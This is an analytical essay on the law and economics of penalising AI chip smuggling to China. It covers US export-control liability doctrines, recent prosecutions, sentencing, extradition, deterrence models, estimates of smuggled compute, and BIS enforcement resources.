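Aiding and abetting a crime requires helping to commit it and intending that it succeed. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a case about a shooting at a drug deal, the Supreme Court held that a helper must learn of the plan early enough to walk away from it. A warehouse worker who relabels the broker's crates knowing that they are going to China illegally is therefore guilty, but a driver is not guilty if he learns where the crates are going only after he has delivered them.

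Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, so prosecutors can charge it even if customs officers stop the goods. Under ECRA it carries the same 20-year maximum as the illegal export, while the general federal conspiracy statute allows only five years. Under *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), a conspirator is also liable for reasonably foreseeable crimes that the others commit to further the plan. An investor who joined the plan and paid for the servers could therefore be guilty of filing false declarations without ever seeing the paperwork.

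Prosecutors often add charges from outside export law. Smuggling goods out of the country carries up to ten years in prison, and the statute also covers people who buy, hide or move goods knowing that someone will export them illegally. Money laundering carries up to 20 years. Besides hiding the profits of a crime, the federal offence includes sending money into the United States to promote certain crimes, including smuggling, even if the money is clean. A Chinese customer's payment for smuggled servers can therefore qualify. The maximum fine for this kind of laundering is $500,000 or twice the sum transferred, whichever is greater, so on a large order it can far exceed ECRA's $1 million maximum.

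### From the sales desk to the boardroom

Suppose a server maker in Texas sells $20 million of servers to a front company. A sales representative enters a false end user on the order, knowing that the sale is illegal. She is guilty even if her boss told her to do it, although a judge may then give her a shorter sentence. A shipping clerk who copies the false name in good faith commits no crime. Civil liability is mostly strict, so BIS could in theory still fine the clerk, but the fine would deter nobody.

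A sales director who tells a representative to commit a violation is as guilty as the representative, even if he never handled a document, because he caused the violation. He is harder to convict, since he may have given the instruction only in conversation. Prosecutors therefore offer junior participants deals in return for evidence against senior ones. The contractor who pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

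The chief operating officer set steep sales targets, cut the compliance team to one person and never asked who was buying the servers. He has probably done more than the sales representative to make violations likely across the company. But he has not committed an export crime, because he did not know about this sale and so could not have intended it to break the law. He would face more legal risk if he had suspected the customer and told staff to keep the details from him.

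In a one-person company, the owner acts, directs and supervises, so the owner's knowledge is also the company's, and prosecutors can convict both on the same evidence. They can't convict the two of conspiring with each other, at least in the federal courts that cover Florida, Georgia and Alabama, because the appeals court there held in *United States v. Stevens* (1990) that a conspiracy needs a second human being. This rule seldom helps smugglers, because they almost always need a buyer, a shipper or a broker.

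### The responsible corporate officer

Food and drug law would treat the chief operating officer differently. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the defendant, John Park, was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The Food and Drug Administration had written to him in 1970 about unsanitary conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors then found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, the agency wrote to him again, and a further inspection in 1972 found the problem reduced but not eliminated. Park said he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him, the judge fined him $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction.

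Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors must prove that the executive's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that the executive failed to do so. They need not prove knowledge or intent. Executives can argue in their defence that they were powerless to prevent the violation. A first offence is a misdemeanour carrying at most one year in prison, but judges sometimes impose prison time. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for the owner of an Iowa egg company and his son, the chief operating officer, after the company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak. Neither had admitted knowing that the eggs were contaminated.

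American export law does not make executives criminally liable merely because they had the authority to stop a violation, since ECRA requires wilfulness for criminal liability. Civil liability may be broader. ECRA forbids a person to "permit" or "approve" a prohibited act, and BIS could argue that an executive who had the authority to stop a shipment and let it go had permitted it. This argument is reasonable against an executive who saw the order and said nothing, but weak against one who had never heard of the customer, because permitting something normally requires knowing about it.

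British sanctions law sets a standard of liability between those of *Park* and ECRA. If a company commits an offence under the Russia regulations, a director or manager is also guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it, or if it happened because of their neglect. To prove neglect, prosecutors must identify something the director should have done but didn't, but they don't have to prove that the director knew about the shipment.

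The case for applying some version of this to chip controls is that executives decide how much a company spends on compliance, but may lose little money themselves if the company is fined. The wilfulness rule also leaves an executive who delegates every questionable customer to subordinates less exposed to liability than one who reads the files.

*Park* is a poor model in one respect, however. Acme's staff could have found the rats by inspecting the warehouse, but diversion happens on other people's premises, where it is deliberately hidden, so a chip company's president can run a good system and still miss it. The doctrine could also punish the wrong person. An officer like the one who ran Cadence's whole compliance programme is responsible for compliance but may lack the staff or standing to stop a sale, and would be an easier target than the executives who set the budget.

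The fairest part of Park's conviction seems to be that the agency had warned him in writing, and a narrower rule would require such a warning. BIS already sends companies letters about particular customers, as it did to Applied Materials about SMIC. Congress could make a named executive personally responsible for acting on such a letter, with a civil penalty for ignoring it and a criminal one only for repeated neglect. The rule would not cover executives who receive no warning, including those at companies BIS has never noticed, but it would stop executives from avoiding liability by leaving the letters unread.

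### The AI chip prosecutions

The Departments of Commerce and Justice said on 16 November 2026 that the government had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Their statement did not name the defendants. Two weeks later, EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five cases. That total matches the three people first charged in the Super Micro case, the ten people in the table below and one company.

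| Case and date of first public charges | Alleged value | People charged | Company charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who used their company, ALX Solutions | No |
| Tampa, Florida, November 2025 | $3.89 million | Hon Ning Ho, who controlled the buyer; Brian Raymond, who owned the supplier; Cham Li and Jing Chen | No |
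| Houston, Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million | Alan Hao Hsu, owner of Hao Global; Fanyue Gong, owner of a New York company; Benlin Yuan, chief executive of a Virginia company | Hao Global |
| Los Angeles, October 2026 | More than $300 million | Greg Lui, owner of EarthMade Computer | No |

The first convictions came in Houston, where Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Justice Department made the pleas public two months later. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and the company had exported, or tried to export, Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them under labels such as "adapter modules".

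Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, half the maximum for an ECRA violation, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026. FOX 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* reported that Hao Global could be fined up to twice its gross gain. If gain means revenue, as the parties agreed in the Cadence case, that would be about $320 million. But the US attorney in Houston described the company as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources", so the government could have collected little of such a fine. The government also seized chips and cash across the operation, which the Justice Department valued at more than $50 million, and this probably mattered more. To keep seized property, the government needs a forfeiture order or the owner's agreement.

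Hsu, a naturalised American, could also lose his citizenship and be deported because of his conviction, a risk that companies do not face. His plea agreement included a warning about this, according to documents obtained by CyberScoop.

Gong and Yuan had not been convicted when prosecutors announced the case. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), each allegedly conspired, independently of the other, with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company. Prosecutors say workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN". Yuan's alleged role shows that liability for helping can extend to someone who is not accused of selling the chips. Prosecutors say he recruited people to inspect the relabelled goods, agreed to tell them not to mention China, and discussed what story to give the authorities after agents detained a shipment. They charged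 him with conspiracy to violate ECRA, and Gong with conspiracy to smuggle, which carries half the maximum sentence.

The Tampa case involves much less money but raises a harder question about suppliers. Ho's company, Janford Realtor, presented itself as a real estate agency, but prosecutors say it never completed a property deal. It allegedly bought its hardware from Raymond's firm in Alabama, which Tom's Hardware identifies as Bitworks, and sent it to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors say 400 A100 chips reached China. Agents stopped ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and 50 H200 chips.

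Raymond could lawfully buy the chips and sell them to a customer in Florida without an export licence. If he thought that Janford would use them in Tampa, he committed no crime, so prosecutors must show that he knew where the chips were going. Janford was an estate agency, which is an unusual customer for supercomputers. That is a warning sign, but prosecutors need more to prove that he wilfully joined a conspiracy.

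*Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that a Tampa man who had used a fake real estate office had pleaded guilty to federal export violations. The man is probably Ho, who prosecutors say controlled Janford, though Chen also lived in Tampa.

The first Los Angeles case began with a criminal complaint, a sworn statement that allows an arrest before a grand jury considers the evidence. Officers arrested Geng and Yang on 2 August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the two "knowingly and willfully" exported chips to China through ALX Solutions, a company in nearby El Monte, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025). The shipments were labelled for Malaysia and Singapore. Exports there did not then need a licence, so the papers looked valid.

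Lui's case is the largest of the four by value, but the allegations are so far unproven. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) lists charges of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. EarthMade allegedly bought servers in 2023 and 2024, named false end users and routed the servers through Malaysia and Singapore.

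According to the indictment, two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally charge to carry goods rather than pay for them, so such payments would be strong evidence that someone was hiding the real buyer. In one order, Lui allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers.

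### Actual sentences and the 20-year maximum

Press reports of these cases tend to add up the maximum sentence for every count. Tom's Hardware, for example, wrote that the Tampa defendants faced up to 200 years. 256 Today's *Huntsville man arrested in scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* lists 12 counts against Raymond, eight of them for money laundering or conspiracy to launder money. Judges normally let sentences for related counts run at the same time, so the number of counts is a poor predictor of time in prison.

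The federal sentencing guidelines are a better predictor of prison time, although they do not bind judges. They give the evasion of national-security controls a starting level of 26, which means 63 to 78 months for a first offender. A guilty plea usually takes off three levels, which lowers the range to 46 to 57 months. A money-laundering conviction can add two levels. Unlike in fraud cases, the starting level does not rise with the value of the goods, so the $3.89 million scheme in Tampa and the $300 million one in Los Angeles would both start at level 26. A judge can give a longer sentence for an exceptionally large scheme.

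Sentences in similar cases have been in this range or below it. Yi-Chi Shih, an engineer who had taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, received 63 months in 2021. A jury had convicted him over a plan to have an associate pose as an American customer to obtain chips with military uses for a Chinese company. In a case about exporting sensitive circuits to Russia, a judge in Texas sentenced the Bulgarian businessman Milan Dimitrov to the 38 months he had already spent in custody, according to the Justice Department (2026). A Washington state resident received 18 months in June 2026 for conspiring to evade export restrictions on Russia, according to Law360's *Wash. Resident Gets 18 Months For Russia Export Conspiracy*.

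These sentences are about 26, 16 and 8 per cent of 20 years. None of the three cases concerned AI chips. Courts may come to treat AI chip cases more severely, given how much weight officials now put on the chips. EconoTimes reported that the five AI chip cases had produced some judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but did not say which defendants the judgments and ruling concerned.

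Raising the 20-year maximum would probably have little effect, because judges impose sentences far below it. A sentencing guideline that accounted for the chips' value or computing power would have more effect. Under the current guideline, a smuggler who has already moved $4 million of servers adds little to his expected sentence by moving another $40 million.

### Who gets charged

In these cases, prosecutors charged a small company and its owner together only in Houston. Elsewhere they charged the people but not the company, presumably because convicting the company would add little. A small reseller's money is usually gone or already seized, and its owner can quickly start another company.

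When large companies such as Seagate, Applied Materials, Cadence and ZTE settled with BIS or pleaded guilty, they paid large penalties, but prosecutors charged no individuals in the same resolutions. One explanation is that large companies can use shareholders' money to protect their executives from prosecution. Knowledge is also spread across more people in a large company, so it is harder to find one person who knew everything that the crime requires.

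But Seagate and Applied also behaved differently from the smugglers. They sold openly on a mistaken reading of the rules, which is not a wilful crime at a company of any size, while the owners in Tampa and Los Angeles allegedly used false papers. Super Micro offers a partial test because it is a large company whose case involves alleged deception. Prosecutors charged a co-founder and not the company, just as they charged individuals and not the company at most of the small firms. This suggests that deception predicts personal charges better than the size of the employer does.

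Neither explanation fits Cadence well, because some of its employees knew they were breaking the law. But they worked in China, which may be the only reason prosecutors did not charge them.

These conclusions rest on a handful of resolved company cases and five sets of AI chip charges, several of them recent. Investigations of large companies take longer, and prosecutors can charge individuals years after a company settles. The cases also include only evaders the government caught, who may be less careful than the others.

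### Defendants beyond American reach

American prosecutors can charge someone who is in another country, but a trial normally can't begin unless the defendant is present. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Taiwan. Two defendants in the Super Micro case, Steven Chang and Sam Shao, are still at large, and Chang is in Taiwan.

An indictment still restricts such people, because they risk arrest whenever they travel to a country that extradites to the United States. Huawei's chief financial officer was arrested this way in Canada. Greece extradited Dimitrov in August 2024. If his 38 months in custody were continuous, he spent more than half of them in Greece. His father and another defendant in the case were still fugitives when the judge sentenced Dimitrov.

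Even with a treaty, extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. This makes extradition harder in export-control cases, because most governments do not make it a crime to break another country's licensing rules. Singapore, for example, has said it has no obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. But lying to a supplier is a crime almost everywhere, and Singapore has used its own fraud law against people in the server trade.

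In February 2025 Singapore charged three men, two Singaporeans and a Chinese national, with fraud by false representation. Prosecutors accuse Aaron Woon and Alan Wei of falsely telling server suppliers in 2024 that the equipment would go only to the authorised end users. They accuse Li Ming of naming a false end user to a supplier in 2023. The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. Prosecutors told the court the case involved transactions of about $390 million. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as a criminal violation of the US Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

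Singapore's fraud charges treat the supplier as the victim, so prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone broke American law, or even that the servers reached China. They must still show that the supplier was deceived. If a senior employee of the supplier had joined the scheme, the buyers could argue that the company already knew the truth.

Taiwan has also prosecuted people at home. Its August 2026 indictment of nine people alleges that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips entered China, according to EconoTimes. Local cases like these reach brokers and sales staff whom American courts cannot, but not the buyers in mainland China. Beijing has no reason to prosecute those buyers because it wants the chips.

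## How large a penalty must be to deter

A fine deters smuggling only if the people planning it expect to lose more than they gain, so the chance of punishment matters as much as the size of the fine. On plausible figures, a fine of twice the sale price would deter a reseller that can pay it if the chance of punishment is above roughly 10 to 25 per cent. Nobody knows the real chance, but so far the government has completed cases over only a tiny share of the chips that researchers think smugglers have moved.

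### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory in a 1968 essay reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). He treated crime as a choice like any other, in which a person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and money would bring elsewhere.

Let *g* be the offender's gain, *f* the penalty and *p* the probability of having to pay it. An unpunished offender keeps *g*, and a punished one ends up with *g* − *f*. The average result is

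(1 − *p*) × *g* + *p* × (*g* − *f*) = *g* − *pf*

Offending pays if this is above zero, so the penalty deters when *pf* > *g*, or equivalently when *p* > *g*/*f*.

The penalty here includes everything the offender loses, such as forfeited property and lawyers' fees. The gain is only the extra profit from breaking the law. If a reseller could earn $20 million by selling its servers lawfully and $80 million by smuggling them, its gain from smuggling is $60 million.

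This simple version assumes that offenders care only about money, can pay the whole penalty, and estimate *p* and *f* correctly. It ignores any delay before the penalty and assumes that offenders are risk-neutral, meaning that a 10 per cent chance of losing $600 million is as bad to them as a certain loss of $60 million. Becker's own model allows for other attitudes to risk. People who dislike risk respond more to a 10 per cent rise in the fine than to a 10 per cent rise in the chance of punishment, while people who like risk respond more to the rise in the chance of punishment.

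Becker concluded from the model that if offenders are risk-neutral, a government can save money by catching fewer of them and fining each one more. Catching offenders uses up money and staff, whereas a fine only transfers money. A 1 per cent chance of a $6 billion fine should deter as well as a 10 per cent chance of a $600 million fine. This does not work for chip smuggling, because few smugglers could pay even the smaller fine.

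### The break-even chance of punishment

Suppose a reseller smuggles servers that cost $240 million and sells them for $300 million. If shipping and bribes cost nothing, the gain is $60 million. A penalty of twice the sale price deters the reseller if *p* is above 10 per cent. The threshold falls to 5 per cent for a penalty of four times the price and rises to 40 per cent for a penalty of half the price.

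The $60 million gain is an assumption, and the real figure may be larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts resale prices for smuggled hardware at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A reseller who bought at the manufacturer's price and kept the whole mark-up would gain $100 million to $150 million on the same $300 million sale.

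| Penalty on a $300 million sale | Chance needed if the gain is $60 million (25% mark-up) | If the gain is $100 million (50% mark-up) | If the gain is $150 million (100% mark-up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the price: $150 million | 40% | 67% | No chance is high enough |
| The price: $300 million | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Twice the price: $600 million | 10% | 17% | 25% |
| Four times the price: $1.2 billion | 5% | 8% | 12.5% |

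If a reseller sells at *m* times cost and the penalty is *k* times the sale price, the reseller breaks even when the chance of being penalised is (*m* − 1)/(*km*). When *k* is 2, this chance stays below 50 per cent however high the mark-up, because the penalty rises with the price.

The table uses the penalty the offender expects, which can be far below the legal maximum. Seagate's fine was about 27 per cent of the value of its sales to Huawei. At that rate, a reseller that gained $60 million on $300 million of sales would face a fine of $81 million, and the chance of punishment would have to exceed 74 per cent to deter it.

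Delay weakens the penalty too. To a firm that discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, a $600 million fine five years from now equals a fine of about $373 million today. This raises the break-even chance from 10 to 16 per cent.

Smugglers who send many shipments are more likely to be caught. If each shipment carries a 2 per cent risk of discovery, a smuggler who sends 20 has about a 33 per cent chance of having at least one discovered. Investigators can then use records from that shipment to uncover the others, so the penalty can cover the whole scheme.

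### Offenders whom fines do not deter

A shell company with $5 million in assets can lose at most $5 million, whatever fine a court imposes. It would profit from a $60 million scheme even if punishment were certain. At a 10 per cent chance of punishment, the threat of losing everything deters it only from schemes that would earn less than $500,000. Raising the maximum fine does nothing, because the company could not pay the present one. The usual answer is to imprison the people behind the company.

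The buyer may also want the chips for something more valuable than resale. Suppose a Chinese developer pays $300 million for smuggled servers that it expects to be worth $1 billion, because they let it train a leading AI model. Its gain is $700 million, so a fine of $600 million would not deter it even if punishment were certain. A fine of $1.2 billion would deter it only if the chance of punishment were above 58 per cent.

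American authorities can seldom fine such a buyer, and selling restricted chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI notes. The penalty falls on the seller, who can pass the cost on to the buyer. A seller with a 10 per cent chance of a $600 million fine needs about $60 million in extra profit to take the risk, which this buyer could easily afford. For keen buyers, the fine works like a tax that doesn't stop the trade but raises the price of smuggled chips, so a given budget buys fewer of them.

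If a government repays part of the fine, the deterrent effect shrinks in proportion. With 80 per cent reimbursement, a $600 million fine costs the offender $120 million, and the probability of being fined needed to offset a $60 million gain rises from 10 to 50 per cent. Full reimbursement removes the effect. Seizing the chips still hurts a state-backed buyer, because the buyer cannot quickly replace hard-to-obtain hardware, even with government money.

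### What the penalty should depend on

US export law ties its largest civil fines to the value of the transaction. Lawmakers could instead tie them to the offender's profit or yearly turnover, or to the amount of compute the buyer obtained.

The table compares these options for two hypothetical offenders that each make an illegal sale of $300 million. One, a large distributor with a turnover of $10 billion, earns $15 million on the sale. The other, a front company with no other business, charges double the manufacturer's price and earns $150 million. Compute is in "H100-equivalents", each the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, at an assumed manufacturer's price of $20,000. The front company's customers therefore get about 7,500 H100-equivalents, and the distributor's get about 15,000.

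| Basis of the penalty | Distributor: fine and break-even chance | Front company: fine and break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the transaction value | $600 million, 2.5% | $600 million, 25% |
| Ten times the profit | $150 million, 10% | $1.5 billion, 10% |
| 5% of turnover | $500 million, 3% | $15 million, never deters |
| $40,000 per H100-equivalent | $600 million, 2.5% | $300 million, 50% |

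Profit fits Becker's condition best, since it is the gain that the penalty has to outweigh, but it is the hardest figure to prove. A company can assign costs to the illegal sale or leave the profit with a foreign affiliate, and a scheme that customs officers stop has earned no profit. Transaction value is easier to prove because it appears on an invoice, but using it penalises a distributor with thin margins far more heavily, relative to its gain, than a smuggler with a large mark-up.

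Basing a fine on turnover makes it large enough for a large company to notice, but the amount has little to do with what the company gained from the violation. Such a fine is useless against a front company formed for a few shipments.

A fine based on compute would come closest to reflecting the harm. The 400 A100 chips in the Tampa case amount to 126 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, while the roughly 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case amount to about 141,000. A compute-based fine could also treat an illegal rental like an illegal sale, which a fine based on the price of a short lease would not. However, officials would have to update the rate as chips improve, and the harm may not rise in proportion to the number of chips.

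Economists often recommend a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of punishment. That formula suits activities that society will tolerate at a price, such as some pollution. Chip controls are meant to stop unlicensed sales, and nobody can convincingly estimate the damage to national security in dollars, so it makes more sense to base the fine on the violator's gain. The most practical rule is probably to set the fine at a multiple of the transaction value or a multiple of the proven profit, whichever is greater, and to have BIS consider the amount of compute when deciding how severely to treat the case.

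### How many chips smugglers have moved

To estimate the chance of punishment, researchers first need to know how much smuggling there is. The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI, is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI compute. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

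Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. It first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave about 530,000.

The second method starts from black-market sales. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of Chinese vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells (roughly 200 to 12,000 a year). It added an allowance for chips that bypass these vendors and got about 700,000 chips. It then combined the two methods' results in a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value for each uncertain number, and gave the first method more weight.

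Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called this data patchy and likely unreliable. Epoch AI reports that CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for the whole of 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, later estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

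Trade records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In most of the cases for which Epoch AI lists a manufacturer's price, that price works out at $15,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent. At those prices, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. Smugglers would produce such a gap if they declared servers as something else on export from Malaysia, though differences in how the two countries record goods in transit could explain some of it.

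One large item in Epoch AI's list is in dispute. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that when Nvidia audited the Singapore company Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had accounted for "substantially" all of them by visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. These chips make up about 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on the list. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none had reached China, but if Nvidia is right, the first method should give a lower figure.

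Some evidence points the other way. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. The report's sources are two people who know the executive, and its count may overlap with cases already on the list.

Counting only documented shipments gives far smaller totals. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The group considers these figures almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips that the records named explicitly.

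### The chance of getting caught

Epoch AI's central assumption is that journalists or investigators discover about 25 per cent of smuggled compute, though it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. It based the 25 per cent partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the figure is not a measurement of chip smuggling. Some discovered schemes also go unpunished. If half of them ended in a penalty, *p* would be 12.5 per cent. A fine of twice the price would then deter a reseller with a 25 per cent mark-up, but not one with a 50 per cent mark-up.

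Completed cases imply a much lower figure. The Houston and Tampa schemes, in which defendants have pleaded guilty, involved about 1,900 H100-equivalents, or 0.3 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate. If the court convicts the main defendants in the Super Micro case, the share would rise to between 11 and 22 per cent, based on Epoch AI's assumption that between half and all of the servers in that case reached China. Because a single case can account for nearly all of the measured chance, that measure is a poor guide to the risk an ordinary smuggler faces.

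Officers intercept far fewer chips than they eventually trace. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers worth RM52.9 million (about US$13 million) at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times (2026), in *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (its headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The exporter had declared them as "computer components". *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (Fortune, 2026) reports another false declaration that October.

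These and the Houston seizures of more than $50 million in chips and cash total about $75 million. Epoch AI's central estimate would be worth about $10 billion to $17 billion at the manufacturers' prices above, so the seizures equal less than 1 per cent of that value. The list of seizures is incomplete, and two of them fall after the period the estimate covers. Even so, smugglers probably expect to lose very few shipments in transit.

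### The money and staff behind enforcement

BIS's enforcement arm had $87 million in fiscal year 2025, Peters told Congress. At the time, it had about 150 criminal investigators to cover all controlled products and countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). Field agents averaged 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. The agency said this workload kept its agents from addressing many potential violations.

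BIS also had just 12 officers abroad. They worked in ten cities, including Singapore, Taipei and Hong Kong, but none was based in Malaysia or Thailand, which are common routes for diverted chips. In the previous fiscal year, the agency completed more than 1,440 checks on foreign buyers in 60 countries, covering all kinds of goods.

Staffing has since grown. By July 2026 BIS had an enforcement budget of $122 million and 25 overseas officers, according to Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, asked Congress for $301 million and 65 overseas officers for the following year. He said that businesses had once treated export controls as "a cost of doing business", and that total BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

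BIS's funding has been erratic. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million from the agency, about a tenth of its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that BIS's total funding had roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 but the agency had no long-term plan for its workforce. New investigators take time to train, and chip cases often last for years, so unstable funding makes it harder to raise the chance of punishment.

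Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That would not have been true in fiscal year 2024, when BIS enforcement had a budget of about $86 million and reported roughly $30 million in fines, forfeitures and restitution. Judging agents by the money they bring in could also lead them to pursue solvent companies that made mistakes instead of smugglers who have hidden their assets. The better reason to hire agents is that fines, prison and seizures all depend on someone finding the violation.

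### Whether harsher penalties work

In Becker's simple model, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of punishment, but research on ordinary crime suggests otherwise. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed this research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. That evidence is specifically about the chance of getting caught, since few studies isolate the chance of conviction after arrest.

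Two of the studies Nagin discusses separate these effects. Lee and McCrary compared offending in Florida just before and after people turned 18, when the courts start treating them as adults. Expected sentences rose sharply at 18, but offending fell only slightly. In Buenos Aires, Di Tella and Schargrodsky studied the police guards posted outside Jewish institutions after a terrorist bombing in 1994. Car theft fell by about three-quarters on the guarded blocks, with little change elsewhere.

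A server reseller has little in common with teenagers in Florida or car thieves in Argentina. Someone planning a $300 million sale has more time to weigh the consequences and may have lawyers, so the size of the penalty could matter more.

Research on companies is more relevant here, but the evidence is weaker. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a Campbell Collaboration review by Simpson and colleagues, pooled studies of laws, punishments and regulatory policies. Punishment alone had no consistent effect on offending. The clearest reductions came from combinations of measures, such as inspections together with penalties and advice. Many of the studies compared companies without random assignment, and regulators punish firms they already suspect, so it is hard to separate the effect of punishment from the reasons for it.

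Later studies have better designs. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen factories. Compliance improved only slightly. The regulator's usual inspections targeted suspicious plants, but the extra ones were random and found few extreme polluters. If the same holds for chips, BIS will gain little from extra officers unless they concentrate on the companies most likely to be fronts.

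Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) studied the US workplace-safety agency, which issued press releases about penalties above a certain size. Johnson compared workplaces near firms fined just above the cut-off with those near firms fined just below it. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry had far fewer violations, and the agency would have needed about 210 inspections to achieve the same improvement. Publicity can evidently make a penalty more effective without increasing its size. Publicity should influence established server makers more than front companies, which have no reputation to lose.

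No study seems to measure how penalties affect chip smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled compute roughly tripled, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, while BIS penalties rose about twentyfold. This does not show that penalties fail, because most of the 2025 penalties were for old sales by companies that weren't smugglers. Faster chips and a temporary US ban on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, also increased the incentive to smuggle.

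The evidence supports raising the chance of detection before raising the maximum fine. A higher maximum would mainly affect offenders who both charge a large mark-up and have enough money to pay, and most of the smugglers prosecuted so far appear to lack the money.

### When penalties stop lawful trade

Heavy penalties can also deter companies from making lawful sales. Suppose a server maker would earn $2 million on a $20 million order from a new Malaysian customer. Suppose also that if the customer is a front, there is a 25 per cent chance that BIS finds out and fines the server maker twice the price, or $40 million. The sale is worth the risk if the chance that the customer is a front is below 20 per cent. If the fine doubles, that limit falls to 10 per cent, and a company that applies it will turn away many honest buyers.

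After large fines for breaches of sanctions and money-laundering rules, international banks closed many of the accounts they held for banks in poorer countries. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, about half of the banking authorities that responded and three-quarters of the large international banks reported a decline in such services. Low profits also contributed to the decline.

In a later lecture, Becker said that governments should consider how likely they are to punish innocent people. Strict liability makes this a serious concern for honest chip sellers.

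But a seller can usually investigate instead of refusing. If a $50,000 investigation reduces the chance that the Malaysian customer is a front from 10 to 1 per cent, the expected penalty under the doubled fine falls from $2 million to $200,000, and the server maker still expects to earn about $1.75 million. On an order that would earn only $50,000, the same investigation would use up the profit, so small honest buyers are the most likely to lose access.

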